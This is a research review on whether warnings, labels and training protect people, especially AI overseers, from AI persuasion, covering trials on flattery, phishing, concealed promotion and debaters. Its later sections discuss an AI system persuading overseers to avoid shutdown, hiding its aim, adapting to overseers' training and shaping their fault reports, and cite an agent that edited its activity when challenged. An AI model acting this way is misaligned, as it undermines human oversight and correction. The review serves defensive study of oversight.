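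The change from before to after can also include drift that isn't persuasion, as Orchinik and Rand point out. Someone who hastily answers 85 may answer 80 the second time without having heard any argument. Because the model argued against each participant's starting position unless that position was near the middle, this drift would look like persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, because the drift affects both groups. But counting drift as persuasion understates the percentage that a warning prevents. If 2 points of an 8-point change were drift and a warning reduced the change by 4 points, the warning would have prevented two-thirds of the persuasion, not half.

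The results may also overstate how well the warning worked. People who have just read that a model may manipulate them can guess how a sensible person would answer, and they can repeat their first rating. The charity choice reduces this problem somewhat because it involved money, but it was only one of the five items in the first experiment's outcome measure.

Adding a warning about the model's side worked about as well as the general warning alone, reducing attitude change by 3.5 points compared with 3.2. But by a rough calculation from the reported test statistic, the true difference could be about three points in either direction, which is as large as the warning's whole effect. The experiment therefore leaves open whether knowing a persuader's aim helps.

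General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.4, so the warning evidently did not turn people against AI in general. It may still have made them reject good information. The experiment could not test this because every participant talked with a model that was arguing for one side. Some participants would have to read the warning and then talk with a model that gave a balanced account, which Orchinik and Rand leave to future work.

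### Learning how developers train a model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which the learner plays a language model in training. The learner first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates model answers to questions, and finally picks which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. A score rises or falls after each choice. The examples include manipulative text, and at one point the learner produces persuasive messages about losing weight.

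The researchers randomly assigned participants to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI, and 274 people remained in the final analysis. Each participant then interacted with one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second tried to get money out of the participant by any means, without naming a cause. The third ran a hotel booking service that promoted certain hotels as "featured".

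People who had done the tutorial were less likely to pay or to choose the promoted hotel, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99). Among people who had watched the video, 32.4 per cent gave in to the agent that asked for money without a cause. An odds ratio of 0.58 would lower that to about 22 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 14 per cent to 32 per cent, and the upper end would mean practically no effect. The researchers told participants that no real money would leave their accounts and asked them to behave as if it would.

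Compliance fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, legitimate or manipulative. They see signs of discernment in the amounts people gave. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity than the video group did (about $72 compared with $63) and less to the agent without a cause ($43 compared with $61). These averages come from very few people. If the video group was split evenly between the three situations, only about 14 of its members paid the agent without a cause.

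The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, meaning how well they understand and can use AI systems. But neither those ratings nor trust in AI predicted who complied, and a mediation test found no evidence that either explained the tutorial's effect. The ratings may be a poor measure of what people learned. Or the material on persuasion, which the history video apparently lacked, may have been the useful part. If so, LLMimic worked as an elaborate warning, and learning how developers train models added little. Fan and colleagues say that a better-matched control group would help to separate these explanations.

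*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) found in a very small trial that teaching people how AI works can also make their judgement worse. In the trial, 36 Estonian school pupils aged 18 or 19 received eight maths puzzles, each with a recommended answer from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong. One group had spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other had read only a general introduction.

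| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 51% |
| Rejected correct advice | 19% | 37% |

Only the increase in rejecting correct advice was statistically significant. If the averages are treated as one person's results, with wrong advice as the signal, discernment (d') fell from 0.73 to 0.37 and suspicion rose. That is worse than the imaginary course A in the discussion of discernment, which left discernment unchanged. But by a rough calculation, the true effect on rejecting wrong advice could be anywhere from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 27. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had rushed through the AI literacy text, which removed careless readers from one group only. The wrong advice in the study consisted of mistaken answers to puzzles, not attempts to persuade.

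Other literacy lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely both to accept wrong AI advice and to reject correct advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that a lesson improved how pupils managed their use of a language model in a science task. These results concern catching a system's mistakes, so they are weak evidence about whether lessons help people resist a system that is arguing for something.

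Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that facts alone aren't enough for a lesson of this kind. Building on McGuire's theory, he says learners have to be fooled by an AI system in a setting where little harm can result. This fits Sagarin and colleagues' finding that students resisted fake authorities best after seeing their own mistake. Komissarov has taught courses based on this idea, but he offers only informal observations of his students and calls it empirically untested for AI.

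### Warnings about flattery

An AI system can influence people by agreeing with them. If an overseer is already inclined to dismiss an odd test result, the system's agreement may be enough to make them dismiss it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for AI systems' tendency to flatter and agree with users even when the users are wrong.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels against it on 2,610 people. Each participant described a real personal dispute, such as one about excluding somebody, to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. The conversation lasted eight turns. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout:

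- **AI label:** the chatbot is AI, not human.
- **Flattery warning:** the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Flattery and harm warning:** the same, with a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Participants then rated the chatbot, how much they felt they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the damage. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with no label.

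| Outcome | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The two flattery warnings significantly reduced trust and perceived objectivity, but no label significantly changed what people thought of their own behaviour or what they intended to do about it.

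The paper's title is firmer than these results allow. The researchers decided in advance to count a label as ineffective if the confidence interval ruled out a benefit of 0.15 or more. Only the longer flattery warning's effect on willingness to repair the conflict, at most 0.09, meets this standard. The other three results are inconclusive, because the shorter warning could improve willingness to repair by up to 0.17, and the intervals for belief in having been right allow benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20 for the two warnings.

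Everyone in the experiment talked with the flattering chatbot, so the results also don't show how much influence there was to reduce. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found that flattering AI made people less willing to repair conflicts, compared with a chatbot that did not flatter them. A comparison group that used an ordinary chatbot would have shown what share of that effect the labels removed.

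Ibrahim and colleagues cite a second negative result, from Marvel and Ju's 2026 working paper *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. In political discussions, flattering AI made people overconfident in what they knew, and warning labels did not reduce this overconfidence.

### Labels, pop-ups and writing assistants

Some laws and bills would require labels on text written by AI systems. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the same text to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100.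 Nearly 95 per cent of the people shown the AI label believed it, but the label made almost no difference to how much they changed their minds.

This null result is more informative than those on flattery. Compared with no label, the AI label could have reduced the change in support by at most about 1.7 points, or less than a fifth of the total, so it is very unlikely that such a label removes half of a message's influence. The finding may not apply more widely, because participants read a single text rather than having a conversation, few people held strong views on the policies, and describing the AI as an "expert" may have lent it some authority. However, older people's support changed about three points less when the message carried the AI label than when it was attributed to a human expert.

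Political advertisers can also use microtargeting, which means choosing messages to suit a person's character, and AI tools make this cheaper. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested a pop-up that covered such an advertisement until the reader closed it. In later versions, the pop-up said that the text seemed to have been tailored to the reader, probably through microtargeting. Across three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 people, each participant rated five advertisements that did not suit their personality, five that did, and five that did and came with the pop-up. Participants rated the advertisements that suited their personality as more persuasive, and the pop-up had no meaningful effect. The experiments were large enough to have at least a 94 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of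 5 per cent.

The advertisements were real ones from Facebook, so no AI system was trying to persuade anyone. Participants rated how persuasive each text seemed, but nobody measured whether it changed their views. The pop-up also gave readers little reason to reject an advertisement, since a tailored advertisement can still make a good point.

In the study most relevant to office work, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, participants wrote about political issues with an AI assistant whose suggestions for completing their sentences favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side. According to Scientific American, most did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed. Warning participants about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports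 that the suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did, possibly because participants were in effect writing the biased views themselves.

An overseer could easily be in the same position. An overseer who writes up a fault with an AI assistant's help may accept its suggestion to call the fault "minor" or "isolated", and later remember this as their own assessment. A warning about persuasive arguments would not help them notice this influence, because the assistant made no argument.

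### Trust and influence

These trials suggest that a company would be misled if it judged whether a warning had worked by asking overseers how much they trust the system. In the flattery experiment, trust in the chatbot fell without a clear reduction in its influence. In the political experiments, the model's influence fell while general trust in AI hardly changed. LLMimic and the history video reduced trust by about the same amount, but compliance was lower after LLMimic than after the video.

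Earlier studies of AI labels may make the labels look more effective because they often measured opinions of the message or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. In another, revealing that an AI had written some advice lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their willingness to use the advice.

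Orchinik and Rand note that people who distrust AI tend to be less persuaded by talking with it. But lowering someone's trust may not protect them, because distrustful people may differ in other ways, such as how firmly they hold their views.

The gap between trust and influence in the flattery experiment is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and participants' belief that they had been right by 0.09, which was not. These effects are too similar to establish that the warning affected one but not the other. The trial does show that a fall in trust is poor evidence of a fall in influence. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings may therefore give people a false sense of protection, as some phishing training seems to have done.

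### Why did some warnings work and others fail?

The trials differ in so many ways that several explanations fit their results.

| Trial | What people learned | How the influence worked | Reduction in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | The model may try to persuade | Argument in a conversation | About half |
| Fan and colleagues | How developers train a model, with examples of persuasion | Requests for money, promoted hotels | Odds of complying 42% lower |
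| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may flatter | Agreement with the user | None established |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Argument in a single text | None detected, at most a fifth |
| Carrella and colleagues | The advertisement is tailored | Advertisements that suit the reader's personality | No meaningful change in ratings |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The AI is biased | Suggestions while writing | None reported |

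One explanation is that warnings help against open argument but not against influence that people don't experience as an attack. People who expect persuasion can look for what an argument leaves out, but when a system agrees with them they have no opposing claim to examine, and when they accept a phrase it suggests they may not notice that the phrase makes a claim. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that their labels may have affected how people consciously evaluated the chatbot, while the flattery worked through feelings of being understood and cared for, which the labels did not change. They also cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere.

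This explanation fits the table best, and Marvel and Ju's result supports it a little. Their participants discussed politics, as Orchinik and Rand's did, but the model flattered them and the warning failed. None of these trials tested the explanation directly. To do so, researchers would have to give all participants the same warning, then have some talk with a model that argues and others with one that flatters.

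The content of the warning may matter too. "This AI may be showing you one side" gives a reader a reason to doubt a well-supported argument, whereas "an AI wrote this" does not. Research on forewarning supports this, but these trials provide only partial evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings about the AI's behaviour were not clearly better at reducing influence than a source label. Orchinik and Rand found no clear difference between a general warning and a specific one. Neither trial tested a source label and a warning of intent on the same persuasive conversation. The content of a warning cannot be the only factor, because people who were told that the writing assistant was biased still adopted its views.

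Timing is the least convincing explanation. The warnings that worked came before the conversation, so people could prepare, while the banner about flattery stayed in view throughout and the pop-ups interrupted the reader. But in a direct test of timing, which covered only writing assistants, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people beforehand and others afterwards, and neither warning helped. An overseer who reads a warning before a conversation may still need a reminder when the system brings up shutdown an hour later, but none of these trials tested one.

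Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two further reasons for their result. People may accept that chatbots flatter others but not think this applies to them, or a warning may make them feel that they now understand the system and can safely rely on it. Both are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Researchers could test the first by adapting Sagarin and colleagues' method. They would let the chatbot flatter people about something clearly wrong, then show them what they had accepted.

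These results may also conflict less than they seem to. By a rough calculation from the reported test statistics, the successful political warning had an effect of no more than about 0.15 standard deviations. The flattery experiment could not rule out effects of that size on people's belief that they were in the right. If the flattery itself had raised this belief by 0.2 standard deviations, the observed reduction of 0.09 would be nearly half of that increase, about the same share as in the political experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so we cannot tell whether their result conflicts with Orchinik and Rand's. The conflict with the AI label result is firmer, since Gallegos and colleagues' interval excludes a reduction by half.

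### How far the participants were from being overseers

Most participants were paid volunteers recruited online, and the rest included school pupils. None of the trials tested engineers or others who judge AI systems professionally. Expertise may help, but the evidence is weak. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI recommendation than those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But the researchers did not assign clinicians' levels of familiarity, so other differences between the clinicians could explain the result. Following a recommendation can also be the right choice.

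Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes immediately after the conversation, and Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session as the tutorial, so the trials give no evidence on whether a warning still works months later. A company can partly avoid that problem by showing the warning before every conversation, which costs almost nothing, but overseers may stop reading it. In Carrella and colleagues' experiments, each person saw the pop-up five times in about eight minutes, whereas an overseer who uses a system every day could see a warning a thousand times in a year. People who resist at first might also be persuaded later, when they remember the argument but not the warning. A delayed test would be needed to find out.

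The decisions in these trials carried little risk. Participants gave an opinion on housing, chose a hotel for a trip they would not take or considered whether to apologise to someone. An overseer deciding on a shutdown may think harder, which should make a warning more useful. But the overseer may also be tired, under pressure to meet a deadline and reluctant to accuse a system that colleagues depend on. These trials therefore can't show whether high stakes would strengthen or weaken a warning's effect.

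The models in Orchinik and Rand's experiments were instructed to change people's attitudes, but the paper describes no instruction to overcome the warning. A model that knew about the warning could start by admitting that it had a side, mention a few points against its own case and invite the person to check a true claim. Someone who had read the warning might take this as evidence that it did not apply.

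## What changes when the persuader adapts and never tires?

Most people in the trials of warnings met the AI system once, for a few minutes, whereas an overseer may work with the same system for a year. A system trying to avoid shutdown could return to the subject every day, fit its arguments to one person, and hide its aim. It could also be an adaptive persuader, which changes its approach in response to the target's reactions and defences, for example after learning what the overseer's training had covered. There is fairly good evidence on personalisation and concealment, little on persistence, and apparently none on how trained people cope with a persuader that knows about their training.

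### AI systems against debaters and fundraisers

Even in a single conversation, AI systems now persuade people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

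The human persuaders were experienced. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
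|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved attitudes by about 13 points. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. The difference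 was then 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This suggests that the AI's lead came from the amount of material it could produce rather than special insight into people. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted the effect on attitudes, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants also had little sense of which persuaders were unreliable, as whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

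The limits changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. A pattern across 13 group averages is also weak evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. But if the explanation is right, an overseer who asks a system to justify itself may receive several dozen claims in 15 minutes, more than anyone could check in that time.

The paper concludes that training human persuaders does not appear to close the gap. None of the participants they tried to persuade had any preparation, so the result doesn't show how well training would protect them.

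In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The experiment measured actual donations, but each participant had at most £1 at stake.

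### Personalisation

Attackers used to spend time researching a person before they could write them a convincing message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing messages from different sources on 101 participants. In the control group, 12 per cent clicked. Personalised messages written by human experts and by a fully automated AI tool each drew clicks from 54 per cent, and AI messages with some human help drew 56 per cent. If the four groups were about equal in size, the true difference between the experts and the AI could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction, so the matching click rates do not show that the two are equally effective. The gap between personalised and control messages is much too large to be due to chance.

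*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger experiment, with 7,700 people. The researchers' system searched for personal information connected with an email address and used what it found to write a message. According to Phishing Tackle, a company in the phishing-training business, these messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each, or about $30 per thousand. BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute that took part, reports that the researchers want awareness training to include personalised attacks and advise organisations to assume that some of these attacks will still compromise accounts.

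Personal detail seems to work partly by lowering suspicion. In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 emails that AI had written using people's public social media posts. The more personalised an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it (rank correlation −0.49). Participants were rating examples, so the results don't show what people would do with such an email in their own inbox. But people are unlikely to report an email they don't find suspicious, so personalisation could also weaken any defence that depends on reports.

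Personalisation has mattered less in political conversations, where some large studies found that tailoring an argument to the reader added little to a strong general argument. One likely reason is that a correct detail about someone's job or last holiday helps a phishing message pass as genuine, which an argument about housing policy doesn't need to do. An overseer might therefore be more vulnerable to personalisation when a system invents a pretext than when it argues openly.

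A persuader can also adjust during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and talk with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of the conversations with the data and 26 per cent of those without. But the chatbot was instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone only in the conversations with the data. Those instructions may explain the difference. If so, a system could do much the same using an overseer's written replies.

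### Persistence

Stamina probably gives AI systems an advantage over human persuaders across months, but not within an afternoon. The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments often held several conversations in a row, and their results did not get worse. Over months, though, an AI system can stay in touch with one person at almost no cost and never needs to give up on them.

Romance scams show how much work adaptive, sustained persuasion takes when people do it. A scammer chats with the victim for weeks or months to build affection and trust, then steers them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people from inside such operations. In one division of about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding victims and building trust through text messages. All 34 insiders interviewed from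 late 2024 onwards said that staff used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None described a fully automated scam, since forced labour was still cheaper.

The same researchers tested whether an AI agent could build trust on its own. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, believing both were people. One was an AI agent that kept a summary of each day's conversation, added typing errors and delays, and restarted lapsed chats. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. About ten volunteers (46 per cent) did so for the AI agent, and about four (18 per cent) for the human partner. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI agent and sent it most of their messages.

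Several limitations weaken this result. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The AI agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have wanted one more than the other. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas a real scammer has months of practice. The study also had no agent that waited for the volunteer to write first, so it can't show how much persistence contributed. Unlike these volunteers, an overseer knows that the other party is an AI system.

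Older research found that repetition can make a message more persuasive or less. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Alice Dechêne and colleagues found that people rate statements they have encountered before as truer, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that the effect occurs even when people know the correct answer. But when John Cacioppo and Richard Petty repeated a persuasive message to students in 1979, agreement rose at first and then fell as the students grew tired of it. A system that made the same case every morning would probably annoy its overseer, but it might avoid this by mentioning in passing, in many different reports, that the last alarms had been false.

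Persistence may matter mainly because the effect of a single conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A system that someone talks to every day could renew the effect, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations maintain the change in attitudes, increase it or become less effective.

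### Concealment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what happens when a model hides its aim. Their 2,012 participants chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five advanced models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, of which books. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

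| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Telling the model to hide its intent roughly halved detection. It also cut the model's lead over the search page from 39 percentage points to 18, so in this setting the model lost some of its persuasiveness by staying hidden. Even so, the hidden version swayed nearly one person in five, and hardly anyone could say what it had promoted.

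As with phishing, most people who missed the promotion never became suspicious. Only 22 per cent of people who faced the openly persuasive chatbot, and 15 per cent of those who faced the concealed version, reported any bias. Those who did usually named the right books.

The warning and labels lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true reduction at no more than about 12 or 13 points, or a third of the chatbot's lead over the search page. That is well short of the halving that one warning achieved in political conversations. But choosing a book is a matter of taste, and a reader who knows that a novel is sponsored may still want to read it.

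A system may also escape notice because it uses no recognisable trick. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, moving an imaginary investment into a particular fund, or making someone prefer one of two food supplements. They told one version to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that were just as one-sided.

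In the conversations on policy, 30.3 per cent of the first version's messages contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second version's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or agreed to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better on some measures of belief. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other people correlated with more, though the model may have turned to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. The results are still a reason not to train overseers to watch mainly for emotional pressure, because a system could persuade them about as well without it.

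The results also varied widely with the setting. The model had the most influence over investments and the least over health. In one health comparison, people who talked with the version given no manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their initial view than people who read the cards. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test on savers in London is therefore a poor guide to how much the same model would influence engineers deciding about a shutdown, which no study has tested directly.

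### Adaptation to the defence

No published trial seems to have tested trained people against a persuader that knew what their training had taught them. Orchinik and Rand, whose warning halved political persuasion, report no version in which the model had information about the warning. In the shopping study, the model was instructed to avoid notice, but the participants facing that version had received no warning. Gressel and colleagues' agent was instructed to deny being an AI, and some volunteers briefly doubted that it was human, but they had no training either. The agent that tried to get malicious code into a public project in July 2026 edited its earlier activity after being challenged, which is a single case of adaptation to a defender.

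The gap matters because a defence can look good until someone attacks it on purpose. Computer scientists learned this with image-recognition systems, which small changes to a picture can fool. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences and designed attacks around the weaknesses they found. They defeated six completely and one partly, although the inventors had tested all nine. Unlike image-recognition software, people can ask a colleague or sleep on a decision. But every training result in this field comes from attacks that took no account of the training, so the results are best read as upper limits on how well the same training would work against an informed opponent.

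A persuader that knew what overseers had been taught wouldn't need to be brilliant to get around it. If overseers had learned that urgency is a warning sign, for example, the persuader could avoid rushing them. Course content is also hard to keep secret from a system that helps staff write documents or search the company's files.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to persuade an overseer succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

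- Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table compares an untrained overseer who gives in to 4 per cent of attempts with a trained one who gives in to 2 per cent. Training that halved the risk would be much more effective than the phishing trials have found.

| Attempts | p = 4% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 34% | 18% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Over 50 attempts, the training still helps noticeably. Over 200 it hardly matters, because the trained and untrained person will both almost certainly give in at some point. Halving p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, roughly doubles the number of attempts the persuader needs for an even chance of success, from 17 to 34. If the persuader loses nothing by trying again, training on its own only delays its success.

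The picture changes if a failed attempt can end the series. Suppose the overseer reports each failed attempt with probability r, and that a report leads the company to stop the system. After any attempt there are three possibilities. The persuader succeeds with probability p, the overseer reports a failure with probability (1 − p)r, or nothing happens and the persuader tries again. Since the series continues until one of the first two occurs, the persuader's total chance is the share of those endings that are successes:

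- Total chance = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)r]

| | r = 10% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| p = 4% | 29% | 12% |
| p = 2% | 17% | 6% |

This total levels off below 100 per cent as attempts increase, unlike the cumulative risk, which keeps approaching it. When p is 4 per cent, raising the reporting rate from 10 to 30 per cent cuts the persuader's chance of success from 29 to 12 per cent. Halving p while reporting stays at 10 per cent cuts it only to 17 per cent.

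That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of reporting, because it compares a tripling with a halving. In terms of odds, the formula makes the persuader's total odds of success equal to the odds on one attempt divided by r, so doubling r does as much good as halving the odds on each attempt. The case for reporting is that it probably has more room to improve. In San Diego, training lowered the odds of clicking by about a tenth, a reduction that would take the 29 per cent in the table to about 27.

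#### What the formulas leave out

The first assumption to fail is that attempts at persuasion are independent. An overseer who has resisted an argument ten times may be better at resisting it the eleventh time, or may be worn down. An adaptive persuader also learns from its failures. If its chance of success rose by one percentage point with each attempt, from 1 per cent on the first to 10 per cent on the tenth, it would have a 43 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10 per cent if its chance on each attempt stayed at 1 per cent.

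People also differ in how easily they give in. Suppose that half of all overseers never give in and the other half give in to 8 per cent of attempts. The average is still 4 per cent, but after 50 attempts only 49 per cent of overseers have given in, rather than the 87 per cent expected if all were equally susceptible. Such differences may explain why 56 per cent of the San Diego hospital staff had clicked after eight months, when about 65 per cent would have done so if everyone had clicked independently at the average rate. This variation lowers the risk for a company that depends on one overseer chosen at random, but it doesn't help if the system can approach ten overseers and needs only one of them.

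Reporting can also be less effective when the overseers who give in most often are the least likely to report it. Suppose half of the overseers give in to 1 per cent of attempts and report 18 per cent of their failures, while the other half give in to 7 per cent and report 2 per cent. The averages are the same as in the table's first entry, but the persuader's chance rises from 29 to 42 per cent.

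The hardest assumption to defend is that overseers can recognise a failed attempt at manipulation. They can only report attempts they notice, so r is the chance of noticing an attempt multiplied by the chance of then reporting it. If overseers noticed manipulation as often as the book buyers did, and reported half of what they noticed, r would be about 11 per cent against an open persuader and 7 per cent against a concealed one. A slow change in an overseer's beliefs may not involve separate attempts that could be noticed and reported.

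The formula suggests that concealment helps the persuader only if it reduces reporting by a larger proportion than it reduces the odds of success. In the shopping study, concealment cut detection by about half but cut the odds of persuading someone by roughly two-thirds, so a persuader at risk of being reported would have done better to argue openly. This is a rough calculation from one experiment about books, and a more skilful model might lose less persuasive power by hiding.

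Finally, the company has to act on an overseer's report. If it investigates for a month while the system keeps talking to the same person, the report has not ended the series of attempts. If it stops the system at every report, each false alarm interrupts work, and overseers may come under pressure to report less.

### Reasons to doubt that AI systems can control people

A sceptic can accept all of these experiments and still deny that AI systems can make a particular person do a particular thing. The largest effects come from favourable conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues used policies that debaters had chosen as the ones they could argue best, and paid participants to read and reply for about 15 minutes. Most of the effect was gone within ten months. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1 bonus.

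Persuasion moves settled commitments much less. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Conversations with AI have a larger effect, but settled commitments still limit it. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points on a 100-point scale towards Kamala Harris, while similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10.

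An average effect is also a poor guide to how any one person will respond. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, opinions did not move in 44 of 93 conversations and moved away from the chatbot in 12. Romance scammers seem to understand this. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described dropping anyone who was poor, slow to reply or persistently doubtful. Scammers profit by finding susceptible people among a great many, which is a different skill from persuading someone they did not choose. An AI system with three overseers has few people to choose from, and its overseers can compare their experiences.

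This is a strong case against the idea that a clever enough system could talk anyone into anything, but a weaker one against more modest aims. A system can avoid being shut down by making its overseer hesitate for long enough, without winning them over. A shift of a few points can decide the matter for someone who is undecided, though not for someone who is certain. Nearly all of the sceptical evidence also comes from single messages, short conversations or election campaigns, so it can't rule out larger effects from months of daily contact.

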